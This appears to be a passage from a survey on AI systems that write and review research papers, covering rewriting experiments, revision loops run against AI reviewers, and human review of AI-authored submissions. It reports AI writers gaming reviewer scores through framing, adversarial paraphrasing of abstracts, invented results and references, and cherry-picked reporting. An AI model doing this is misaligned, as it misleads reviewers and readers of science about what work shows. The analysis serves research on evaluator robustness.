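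The negative versions support that reading. With GPT-5.5 as both rewriter and reviewer, assertive novelty claims raised the scores of the lowest-scoring papers by 0.58, and cautious claims by 0.50, so almost all of the gain appeared with either kind of claim. A system that rewrites only its worst-scoring drafts and compares scores before and after would show similar gains even if the rewriting improved nothing.

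### Does clearer text deserve a higher score?

One objection to both rewriting experiments is that a paper may deserve a higher score if the rewrite made it clearer, since conferences ask reviewers to rate clarity.

Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable. They reply that their rewrites involved no new experiments and no checking by the authors, and aimed at the AI reviewer's preferences. They add that widespread rewriting would make papers more alike. Using a numerical measure of how similar two texts are, they found that the abstracts and introductions of the rewritten papers were 6.5% more similar to one another than those of the originals. (They report 6,903 pairs of papers, though 60 papers make only 1,770.)

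This doesn't fully answer the objection. A text can be clearer even if nobody checked it, and two papers can become more alike because both have improved. The best test would be for experts to compare the two versions without knowing which was which, but Baumann and colleagues don't report one.

The subscores in the later study by Li and colleagues are more informative. If reviewers were rewarding clarity, the presentation score should have moved most. For evidence framing and novelty stance, the gap between the two versions was larger in soundness and contribution, which are supposed to describe the research. Changes in the overall score also had little to do with changes in the presentation score. Their rank correlation never exceeded 0.30 for any combination of rewriter, reviewer and instructions, while for contribution it reached 0.80. (Some reviewers hardly ever changed a paper's presentation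 score, which keeps that correlation low.)

A sentence pointing out an important comparison could still justify a higher soundness score, because a reviewer may miss that comparison in a dense table. The penalty for caution is harder to defend. Cautious claims about novelty lowered scores by 0.35 points on average, nearly twice as much as assertive claims raised them. If some of the originals overstated their novelty, as papers often do, the reviewers gave the more accurate versions lower scores. In the eight-draft model, this is a negative correlation between correctness and appeal, which makes selection by score harmful if it is strong enough.

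### What the experiments hold fixed

That argument depends on the two versions reporting the same science, and Li and colleagues can't guarantee that they do. They told the rewriters to preserve the methods, settings, reported values and findings. Software then checked that the citations, labels, image files, code and supported mathematical environments were intact, and sent the paper back for repair if they weren't. The researchers kept these checks loose so that the rewriters could change prose, captions, tables and the presentation of results throughout the paper.

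So the software wouldn't detect a caption that turned a narrow win into a decisive one, or a rewrite that left out a comparison. If a comparison is left out, the reader has less evidence, and a lower soundness score is fair. Such changes would be most likely in evidence framing, where the effect was also largest. Baumann and colleagues found invented material in rewrites by similar models, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although those models were told to fill gaps and these were told to preserve the findings.

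The experiments therefore answer different questions:

| | Fabricated papers | One rewrite toward a higher score | Rewrites in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research behind the paper | None | The authors' own | The authors' own |
| Reported results | Invented, and different for each strategy | Sometimes added to | Supposed to stay the same, with loose checks |
| What the writer knew | Its strategy | An AI review and score of the original | The dimension and direction |
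| Compared with | A threshold based on real papers | The original paper | The original paper and the opposite version |

The fabricated papers give the clearest evidence that AI reviewers can score incorrect papers highly, but they are the weakest evidence about wording. The two-way rewrites come closest to isolating the effect of wording, and they show the smallest effects. This roughly fits the idea that AI reviewers respond more to the results a paper reports than to how it describes them, though the reviewers and scales differ too much for a precise comparison. If so, a writer that can invent results could get higher scores by doing so.

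### Telling reviewers to be strict

A conference or developer might try to fix the problem by telling the reviewer to ignore style. Li and colleagues tested strict instructions that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it affected the scientific assessment.

The reviewers' average score for the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of papers scored lower. The papers' ranking stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of scores.

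Strict instructions did not make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric. The score gap between versions that stressed the evidence and versions that played it down grew from 0.46 points under standard instructions to 0.72 under strict ones. The gap for novelty stance grew from 0.47 to 0.61, and the gap for scope barely changed. Li and colleagues conclude only that strictness had no consistent effect, because individual reviewers moved in different directions. Perhaps reviewers told to look for evidence pay more attention to sentences that emphasize it. The lower scores under strict instructions may also have left more room for increases. Under standard instructions, Gemini already gave the original papers an average of 7.7.

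The same comparison shows that the effect on a single paper is hard to predict. The papers that gained from rewriting under one set of instructions were mostly not the ones that gained under the other (the rank correlation was 0.08). Much of the change in any one paper's score is probably chance, and the preferences show up reliably only across many papers. An author with one submission would therefore find them hard to exploit, but training could exploit them because it uses thousands of drafts.

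### What a trained writer would stand to gain

Training on CycleReviewer's scores raised CycleResearcher's average by 0.24 points. In the study by Li and colleagues, stressing the evidence in a finished paper raised scores by 0.29. The two studies used different reviewers, so the comparison is rough, but a gain as small as CycleResearcher's could come entirely from a change in emphasis.

All five AI reviewers generally preferred assertive novelty claims, prominent evidence and broad scope to their opposites. A writer would get much of the benefit by using one memorized style for all of them, so these preferences give it only a modest reason to model its audience.

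A writer would still gain from knowing which model will review its paper, because the reviewers disagreed about whether a rewrite beat the original. GPT-5.5's positive rewrites raised Qwen's scores by 0.28 points and lowered Sonnet 5's by 0.20. If a paper is equally likely to go to either reviewer, a writer that always used these rewrites would gain about 0.04 points on average. A writer that could tell the two reviewers apart would use them only for Qwen and gain 0.14 on average. Li and colleagues didn't tell their rewriters which model would review the paper, so their experiment shows the size of this incentive but doesn't test whether a writer would act on it.

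## Revising a paper repeatedly against a reviewer's feedback

A writer that can query an AI reviewer without limit can treat revision as a search. It gets a review, identifies the complaints, edits the paper and asks for another review. If the new version does better, the writer continues from there. Otherwise it returns to the previous version, so a wrong guess about what will improve the review wastes only one round.

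Feedback can help this search through comments, which suggest what to edit, and scores, which show which version to keep. A loop can use one without the other, and this matters when the results seem to conflict.

### Eight rounds on 500 preprints

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on more than 500 unpublished preprints in machine learning, computer vision and language processing. They left out papers that AI reviewers had scored very low or well above the acceptance threshold.

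The writer could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, as long as it added no scientific claims that the original didn't support. It could rephrase the descriptions of methods and results but had to keep the facts. It could not change tables, figures, equations, proofs or numbers.

The AI reviewer first wrote three reviews of the original paper. The writer then revised the paper for up to eight rounds. In each round, it listed the recurring complaints and chose edits from a pool of more than twenty general strategies. It avoided kinds of edits that had already backfired and left alone the strengths the reviewer had praised. The reviewer then wrote three reviews of the new version.

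To decide whether to keep a revision, a separate model compared its reviews with those of the original paper. It rated how much the praise had grown and how much harsher the criticism had become, each from −10 to +10. A revision qualified only if praise had risen by more than 1 and criticism had worsened by less than 1. (A third condition set a minimum for the net improvement.) The system then calculated

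selection score = 0.8 × average rating + 0.2 × (change in praise − change in criticism)

and kept the revision if it beat the best version so far. The second part has a small weight but a wide range. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, the difference in brackets averaged 6.21 for accepted revisions, which is worth 1.24 in the formula. The final rise in the rating was 1.47, worth 1.18. The loop was therefore optimizing the tone of the reviews about as much as the rating.

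| AI reviewer | Rating before | Rating after | Gain | Papers gaining at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | +1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | +1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | +0.91 | 58.4% |

The average gain across the three reviewers was 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Reviewers could give only ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so the typical gain was about one step, such as from 3 to 5 or from 5 to 6.

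Random variation in the ratings explains little of this. For Sonnet 4, the least consistent reviewer, three ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.28, so the average of three ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.16. By chance alone, the highest of eight such averages would exceed a typical one by about 0.23 points.

### Gaming without the intent

Yang and colleagues also tried three simpler writers on a subset of the papers. One follows the one-pass method of Baumann and colleagues, and another is a scaled-down version of the search in Kaneko's *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

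| Writer | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper after one set of reviews | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Eight rounds on the abstract alone | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Eight rounds on the whole paper, no adversarial aim | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| The full system | +1.53 | +1.02 |

The third writer is the most relevant to ordinary research systems because it wasn't instructed to game the reviewer. It used the same language model as the full system, with the same number of rounds and reviews, but applied a fixed set of common edits, such as rewriting the abstract and expanding the discussion. Its revisions also didn't have to pass the test on praise and criticism. It still achieved more than half of the full system's gain, so a developer who only wants better papers could get much the same effect by giving the writer a reviewer to work with.

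This writer wasn't entirely naive, though. The researchers gave it strategies they describe as high-frequency, so they may have picked edits they already knew worked. The writer also differs from the full system in its aim, its choice of edits and its rule for accepting them, so we can't tell which of the three caused the remaining gap.

### Whether the papers got better

If a writer raises a paper's review score without trying to game the reviewer, some of the increase may reflect a better paper. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. In its system, one language model proposes review criteria and another scores papers on each one. A statistical model then uses those scores to predict how many citations a paper will have after a year. The system repeatedly adjusts the criteria to improve the prediction, then uses them to revise a paper. It scores each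 new version and continues from the best, under instructions not to alter experimental results.

Human experts preferred the revised papers to the originals 79% of the time, so repeatedly revising a paper against an AI reviewer's scores can produce text that people also like better. This preference still measures approval and doesn't show that the revised papers are more correct.

Yang and colleagues checked something closer to correctness. Three people compared the original and revised versions of 30 papers without knowing which was which. They rated how well five aspects of the science had survived, from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same):

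| Aspect | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experimental setup | 1.93 |
| Method | 1.87 |
| Core contribution | 1.63 |
| Results | 1.60 |
| Conclusions and main claims | 0.97 |

By the researchers' own threshold, the science was the same in 20 of the 30 pairs. They treat the low rating for conclusions as a matter of framing. But a revision that makes a paper claim more than its tables support makes it less correct, even if every number stays the same. The revisions could also have made the conclusions more accurate, because one strategy in the pool was to scale back overstated claims. The annotators rated only whether the versions differed, so the direction of the change is unknown.

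### Praise is easier to win than criticism is to remove

Over all rounds, including those whose revisions the system discarded, praise grew in 86.1% and shrank in 12.4%. Criticism got milder in 68.4% of rounds and harsher in 31.6%. Sometimes praise and criticism both increased, and criticism got harsher in 15.8% of the rounds where the rating rose. Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are easier to impress than to convince. This makes sense, since a reviewer can pick up a claimed strength directly from the text, but editing the text doesn't supply a missing experiment, and a paragraph defending its absence may draw attention to it.

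But the selection rule may account for part of the difference. Each new version was compared with the original paper but was edited from the best version so far. After the first success, that best version had already earned more praise than the original, so the next version would probably earn more too, even if the new edit did nothing. The rule didn't require milder criticism, so the best version had less of an advantage over the original on that measure.

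One paper shows both effects. It proposed a quality measure for a data-analysis technique and tested it on two datasets. Sonnet 4.5 gave it a 3 and listed six weaknesses. The revised paper got a 6 with the same datasets, methods and numbers, and the new review dropped three of the weaknesses and criticized the other three more mildly. The first review had complained that two datasets were too few. The revised paper described the two as complementary, and the new review repeated that description as praise, though it still called the experiments narrow. The contribution rating rose from 2 to 3, and the soundness and presentation ratings also rose.

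Yang and colleagues say that the revision resolved none of the six complaints, which seems too strong. The reviewer had complained that the paper didn't analyze computational complexity, and was right to drop that complaint after the writer added an analysis to the discussion. The reviewer had also complained that the paper lacked a comparison with similar measures. The writer explained why one such comparison would be impractical but didn't provide it.

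Ratings for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as results on a single dataset, leveled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, with most of the improvement in the first few rounds. These papers tended to stop just short of the acceptance threshold, since the review form defines 5 as marginally below it and 6 as marginally above it. The plateau suggests that the evidence still had some influence on the reviewers' ratings. But the average final ratings from both Claude models, 5.27 and 5.42, fall in the same range, so papers with such gaps may not have done much worse than the rest.

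### Rewording only the abstract

Kaneko's full search changed only the abstract. At each of 32 steps, the writer produced eight paraphrases, and the AI reviewer scored the paper eight times with each one, for a total of 2,048 reviews per paper. The writer received the previous step's paraphrases with their average scores and an instruction to write one likely to score higher, but no reviewer comments. Software discarded paraphrases that strayed too far from the original meaning or sounded unnatural.

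The papers were preprints that conferences had not accepted and the AI reviewers had scored below half of the maximum. For those in ICLR's format, the average score was 4.2 with the original abstract. As a control, a model wrote just as many paraphrases without seeing any scores, and the average rose to 4.6. When the model could see the scores, the average rose to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on which model wrote the abstracts and whether it could see the whole paper.

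This is the clearest evidence that feedback improves on plain rewriting. But Kaneko doesn't state explicitly whether the control kept its highest-scoring paraphrase. If it didn't, some of the advantage comes from selection.

The new abstracts seem to have kept their meaning. Three doctoral students compared 64 of them with the originals and gave average ratings of 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2, about the same as for ordinary paraphrases. The reviewers in this experiment were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4, which are all old models now.

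### Loops that don't keep the best version

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) ran ten rounds of review and revision on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for major language-processing conferences. A single open model, Qwen3.6-35B, both reviewed and edited the papers. In the main setting, it could make only cosmetic changes. The system never went back to an earlier version, and the study compared the original's score with the score after ten rounds.

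| Edits | Score rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, just scored again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Larger changes neither banned nor encouraged | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

In the control, shown in the first row, the reviewer changed its score for more than half of the papers even though nobody had edited them, so editing can't account for all of the 36% whose scores rose. Cosmetic editing made rises outnumber falls by 14 percentage points, when they would otherwise have been about equal. The effect was stronger for papers that human reviewers had rejected, with scores rising for 42% and falling for 19%.

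Selecting the highest score can be misleading when the reviewer is inconsistent. A system that scored each paper ten times without editing it, then kept the highest score, would report "improvement" in a large share of papers.

Allowing the editor to invent evidence helped less than the researchers had expected. It mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing anything bolder. A model that fabricates a whole paper, as GPT-5 did in the earlier experiment, can avoid such contradictions by making all the parts consistent.

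*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) simulated a conference where authors resubmit rejected papers. It began with 100 real ICLR submissions and 100 AI-written papers on the same topics. A language model had predicted the results in the AI-written papers without running experiments. An AI reviewer accepted papers with an average score of at least 6. A language model used the reviews to revise the rejected papers and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds in total.

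The first revision raised the average score from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 rejected AI-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers. The reviewer had accepted all the AI-written papers by the third round, but 5% of the human-written ones were still failing in the sixth. Low-scoring human papers were disproportionately about bias, risk and other critical subjects.

These figures probably overstate what revision achieved. Only rejected papers were resubmitted. Some of them had been unlucky the first time, and each resubmission gave them another chance to pass by luck. If a human-written paper had a one-in-three chance of passing on each resubmission, regardless of how it was revised, about 13% would still be failing after five tries. The reported result is close to that if 5% means five of the original 100 papers, which is 14% of the 35 that were resubmitted. This explanation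 fits the AI-written papers much less well, since all 22 passed within two tries.

Some of the revisions improved the text. Human annotators examined the reviewer's complaints about the AI-written papers and set aside 56 that no edit to the text could have fixed. They found improvement in 81 (47%) of the other 174.

### Does a review help more than another rewrite?

A different team, Li and colleagues, studied two-way rewrites and found that a second rewrite did no better on average with a review than without one, which seems to contradict the idea that feedback helps. Gains also shrank after the second pass.

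| | Rounds | Feedback to the writer | Keeps the best version? | Limits on editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Up to 8 | Comments and scores | Yes | Evidence fixed |
| Kaneko | 32 | Scores only | Yes | Abstract only |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 10 | Reviews | No | Cosmetic edits, in the main setting |
| Li and colleagues | A few | A review before the last rewrite | No | Scientific content to stay the same |

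Selection most likely explains the conflict, since the two loops with the largest gains kept the best version and the other two experiments didn't. Yang and colleagues accepted 30.8% of revisions, or about two and a half per paper over eight rounds. Their average gain of 1.21 is therefore about half a point per accepted revision, close to the 0.45 gained from a single rewrite in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues. The larger gains may require no special skill at revising, because a loop can accumulate a few ordinary improvements and discard the revisions that fail.

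The writers also differed in how much they could learn from a review. Li and colleagues had already told their writer to push all six dimensions of rhetoric in the positive direction, so a review could add little. The writer in the eight-round loop had more than twenty strategies and needed a way to choose among them.

Differences between the papers and reviewers probably contributed too. Papers in the eight-round loop started with average ratings between 3.8 and 5.1, while the rewritten papers in the other study averaged 6.3 under standard instructions, so their ratings had less room to rise. Scores from GPT-5 mini, the only reviewer both teams used, rose the least in the loop. The other study also used newer models, including Sonnet 5, which often marked rewritten papers down. In the loop, the same model was both writer and reviewer, which tends to raise scores.

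The limits on editing explain less, because both teams ruled out new experiments. Neither writer could properly answer a request for more evidence, which is often the most useful comment in a review.

Some of the gain after a review may come from rewriting alone. In the simulated conference, review-guided revision added 0.36 points to the scores of human-written papers. When Li, Gu and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text of human-written papers without any review, the average score rose by 0.25, from 5.69 to 5.94. The comparison is rough because the two groups of papers were different.

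The evidence that scores help is stronger than the evidence that comments do. Kaneko's writer did well with scores alone, and none of these experiments isolates what comments add to a loop that keeps its best version. A fair test would run two copies of such a loop for the same number of rounds, giving one the reviews of its own paper and the other reviews of an unrelated paper. Any difference in the final scores would show the value of the comments.

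### Audience model or trial and error?

The eight-round loop records the reviewer's complaints, the strengths the reviewer noticed and the kinds of edits that led to harsher reviews, then uses these notes to plan the next revision. This is adaptation to comments, the second of the three senses of an audience model. The developers built the note-taking into the system, so it doesn't show that the writer learned to do it.

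A writer that understood its reader well should be able to predict how the reader will react. The system wasn't very good at this, since it discarded more than two-thirds of its revisions, and its attempts to soften criticism often made the criticism worse. Some of those failures were unavoidable because later rounds had less left to gain, but the system still seems to have relied more on trial and error than on predicting the reviewer's reactions.

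Kaneko's results look even more like trial and error. Papers whose scores rose more did not get noticeably more positive reviews. When another model paraphrased the winning abstract again, part of the gain disappeared. If the writer had found a more convincing way to explain the research, a faithful paraphrase should have kept most of the gain. The search seems to have found particular wordings that happened to score higher.

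Those wordings also worked on other reviewers, though. Across all five conference formats, the reviewer that had guided the search gave the original papers an average of 2.7 and the optimized ones between 4.2 and 4.5. Other reviewers gave the optimized papers between 3.2 and 3.8. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with scores rising by an average of 1.42 points from the reviewer that had guided the revisions and 0.88 from the others. (All the gains in that comparison are multiples of one-fifteenth, so it may rest on as few as five papers with three reviews each.) Much of what the loops found was therefore a style that several AI reviewers score highly, and finding such a style doesn't require a model of the audience.

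The rest of the gain could come from tailoring papers to the reviewer, but that doesn't require the writer to model its audience either. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compares 504 ICLR 2026 papers with versions rewritten to sound more confident. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions higher than the originals, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them lower. A loop that tried random changes in tone and kept whatever scored best would produce bolder papers for the first two reviewers and more restrained ones for the others. The writer would appear to know what each reviewer preferred, even though the loop used only the scores.

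To test whether the writer has learned a reusable model of its audience, a researcher would have to withhold the feedback. The writer would first revise a few dozen papers for one reviewer and keep its notes. It would then write up a new set of results for that reviewer and for a different one, with no reviews of either draft. If each reviewer preferred the draft meant for it, the writer would have learned something about its readers that it could use again. The loops described here couldn't have produced such knowledge because the writer starts each paper from scratch, but a system that saved its notes between papers or trained on its own successful revisions could.

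## AI-written papers judged by human experts

Some developers have submitted papers by automated writers to conferences and workshops, where people review them alongside ordinary submissions. In each of the few published cases, people chose or checked something before the reviewers saw the paper, and what they did affects how much we can infer about the automated writer from the verdict.

### Three submissions to a workshop

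The team behind The AI Scientist submitted three AI-generated papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at ICLR 2025 about ideas in deep learning that don't work as hoped. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference and are easier to get into. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The ICLR leadership and workshop organizers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

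The technical report *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how people set the topic and chose the submissions. The system produced about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme, then about twenty more after the team changed the prompt to favor real-world applications. The team picked three ideas, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text.

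In their later *Nature* paper, Yamada and colleagues list the criteria for choosing which papers to submit: whether the idea fit the workshop, whether the formatting was right, and whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Reviewers couldn't apply the last criterion because they had only the PDF. So the papers had already passed a human check for correctness before anyone at the workshop read them.

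Reviewers gave one of the three papers 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the acceptance threshold. The successful paper tested a way of helping neural networks cope with new combinations of familiar parts, using made-up arithmetic problems. The method added a penalty during training whenever the network's representation of its input changed a lot from one step to the next. The penalty didn't help much and sometimes hurt, and the paper reported that.

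The team had arranged beforehand to withdraw any paper that passed peer review, so the organizers never held a meta-review. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) concedes that the organizers could have rejected the paper at that stage. According to the *Nature* paper, the organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

Three papers are too few to estimate the system's success rate precisely. With one success, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue with a 70% acceptance rate. Jeff Clune, a senior member of the team, called the system's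 papers "okay but not great".

### Errors the reviewers didn't mention

The team also reviewed the successful paper itself, with access to the code, and found several problems:

| Problem | Could a reader find it in the PDF? |
|---|---|
| About 57% overlap between the training and test data | No, it was in the code |
| The penalty acted on the network's input embeddings, but the text suggested its hidden states | Only that the description was unclear |
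| A caption misinterpreted the validation loss | Yes |
| A figure contradicted the text's claim about which network did better | Yes |
| The paper credited a well-known type of network to a 2016 textbook author instead of its inventors | Yes, with some background knowledge |

Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. Neither those reviews nor the team's summary of all three mentions any of these problems. The reviewer who gave a 7 was fairly confident and praised the baseline and the ablations. This reviewer also described the penalty as acting on hidden states, and so approved of a method that the system hadn't tested. The other reviewer gave a 6 and chose a confidence level meaning that they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

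The overlap between the training and test data is potentially the most serious problem. If it was large, the test partly measured memorization. The penalty was meant to help with unfamiliar problems, and the test may have contained too few of them to show a benefit. Yamada and colleagues treat the overlap as a possible threat to the results, but still considered the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop. They thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

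None of this looks much like persuasion. The confusing description of the method could easily have lowered the paper's scores, and the wrong citation didn't help. The paper did suit its audience, since the workshop wanted negative results and one reviewer praised it for fitting the theme. But the developers had put that theme in the prompt, along with writing instructions made for this kind of workshop, so the system had already been given what it needed to know about its readers.

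### Higher scores from newer models

Three submissions are too few to show whether the system is improving, so Yamada and colleagues used their Automated Reviewer to compare versions of the system. They used its scores only for this comparison, not to train the writer, revise the drafts or choose the workshop papers.

The team measured the reviewer's accuracy by having it judge past ICLR submissions and comparing its decisions with the conference's. One set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. Another came from 2025, after the underlying model's training cutoff, so those decisions couldn't have been in its training data. For a human benchmark, the team used an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two committees independently judged about 10% of the submissions.

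| Reviewer | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 52% | 17% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for papers the conference accepted and one for papers it rejected. Sakana AI takes these results to suggest that the Automated Reviewer is as reliable as human reviewers. The averages are about the same, but the Automated Reviewer accepts more of the papers that the conference rejected, and human reviewers reject more of the papers that it accepted. If a conference accepted 32 of 100 submissions, then at the 2025 error rates the Automated Reviewer would accept 27 of those 32 and 35 of the other 68, so more than half of its acceptances would be papers the conference rejected.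 Human reviewers would accept 15 of the 32 and 12 of the 68.

The team also reports that the Automated Reviewer had a higher F1 score than people. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer finds with the share of its own acceptances that are right. The Automated Reviewer scored 0.62 on the older ICLR papers, where random guessing scored 0.47, and people scored 0.49 on papers from another conference. This comparison means little because F1 depends on the share of papers accepted, which differed between the two conferences. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that comparing different sets of submissions isn't exact.

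The team then ran The AI Scientist with language models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5. Papers by newer models scored higher, and release date accounted for about half the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Scores also rose when the system could run more experiments for each paper. Sakana AI calls the trend across models a scaling law for paper quality.

Quality may well have improved. Newer models write better code, so they are more likely to implement an idea correctly and finish the experiments. The result on experiments supports this reading, since extra experiments add evidence without making the prose smoother.

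Newer models may instead write papers that better suit the Automated Reviewer, which can't see the code. The rewriting experiments showed that AI reviewers respond to how prominently a paper presents its evidence, and newer models may present it more prominently even without training on review scores. The extra experiments could also raise scores by improving presentation, because the system chooses between branches partly by the quality of their plots, and with more branches it has more plots to choose from.

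Probably both happened. Someone could estimate how much each contributed by auditing the code behind papers by older and newer models, as the team did for the workshop paper. If overlapping datasets and wrongly implemented ideas were rarer in the newer papers, the higher scores would at least partly reflect better research.

### Zochi at ACL

ACL is the leading conference on language processing, and its main program is much harder to get into than a workshop. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20%. One of the accepted papers, on ways to get language models to break their safety rules, came from Zochi, a research system made by the company Intology. According to Intology's *Zochi publishes a paper*, the paper's meta-review score of 4 put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

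Intology describes Zochi as the first AI system to pass peer review independently at a conference of this rank. Intology says people chose the general subject, and Zochi found the specific idea, implemented it, ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. People made the figures and corrected formatting and small writing errors. They also reviewed the work internally several times, checked all the results and code before submission, and wrote the rebuttal.

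The acceptance is still good evidence that the system can produce an idea and experiments that experts value. It is poor evidence that the system can get results right or persuade reviewers by itself, because people helped with both. Internal checks might have caught a serious error in Zochi's results, and a person wrote any reply that might have changed the reviewers' minds. An earlier version had also appeared at ICLR workshops, so the work had already been through human review once.

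People also helped with other accepted papers. AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) reported that ICLR's Tiny Papers track had accepted papers that a system called Carl produced with minimal human involvement. Sakana AI, a competitor, notes that people had written Carl's related-work sections, polished the language and edited the citations. It also notes that reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track accepted the papers anyway because it is meant to be inclusive.

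*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a paper was accepted for a talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. The AI system's developers submitted only this paper, which is about training neural networks without the usual backpropagation algorithm, after people had thoroughly checked and edited it. They say that human researchers produced the paper using the system as a tool.

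Authorship rules limit the number of clean tests. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference doesn't allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must state how they used AI. Sui also said conferences usually can't reliably detect AI-written text. Some papers written mostly by AI have probably been accepted without anyone outside the team knowing, so they can't serve as evidence.

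### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. The organizers' paper, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), reports that the conference received 253 complete papers. Three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each one from 1 to 6. Each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 then went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organizers considered both the AI and human reviews and accepted 48 papers.

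Authors had to disclose how much of each stage AI had done. In 23.3% of submissions, AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage, from the hypothesis to the writing. The share was 14.9% among accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers tended to involve more human work. The percentages imply acceptance rates of about 12% for these nearly autonomous papers and 21% for the rest. But only about seven nearly autonomous papers were accepted, so the difference could easily be due to chance. AI did most of the work at every stage in 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers, which is almost no difference. These figures all rely on what authors reported.

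The AI reviewers differed widely in strictness, with average scores over all 253 papers of 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.23 from Gemini. A paper with a 2 from GPT-5, a 4 from Claude and a 6 from Gemini would just have reached the human stage. On the 79 papers that got there, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Because these papers had been chosen for their high AI scores, the experts probably gave the lower score in most of their disagreements with Gemini. Human experts also scored CycleResearcher's selected papers lower than its AI reviewer did.

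In one case, Gemini called a paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer noticed that it didn't show a complete analysis of its three datasets. The reviewer wrote that either the authors hadn't finished the experiments or "only the positive results were cherry-picked for presentation". This closely resembles the earlier example of a writer that hides two disappointing datasets in an appendix. The reviewer suspected selective reporting from the text alone, but nobody established which explanation was right or whether the AI system or its human co-authors had decided what to leave out.

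The AI reviewers caught some errors. One found a statistic in the text that didn't match the table, and all three found contradictions between another paper's abstract and its content. The organizers also ran software that searched the web for every reference. It found nothing suspicious in 111 papers, or about 44%, and flagged at least one reference in each of the others. Some flags may be false alarms, since the software flagged any reference it couldn't match online. Authors complained that their AI systems invented references and overstated weak results.

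The conference therefore gives a wider view of AI-led papers than three hand-picked submissions do, but human experts read only the papers that AI reviewers rated highly. Some authors also submitted specifically to get feedback from the conference's AI reviewers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) gives this as its developers' reason for submitting.

### Why acceptance can't settle the question

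Suppose half of a system's papers are correct, and reviewers accept 60% of the correct papers and 30% of the incorrect ones. The overall acceptance rate is 45%, and two-thirds of the accepted papers are correct. The developers then release a new version with a 60% acceptance rate.

This is what would happen if every paper had become correct. It is also what would happen if half of them were still incorrect but had become as convincing as the correct ones. In that case only half of the accepted papers would be correct, which is worse than before. The acceptance rate is identical, so telling the two apart requires checking the papers themselves. (A mathematics paper with a machine-checked proof is an exception, since software has already done much of the checking.)

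Reviewers can miss even errors that anyone could catch by looking up a reference. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined all papers published at ACL and two other major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, including their workshops, and found references to nonexistent work in nearly 300. Whether people or AI wrote them, these papers had all been accepted, even though a nonexistent reference is much easier to find than an overlap between training and test data.

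Chance also affects which papers are accepted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that, according to the NeurIPS experiments, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated its review. They add that automated papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, a system that submitted 40 would get at least one accepted 87% of the time.

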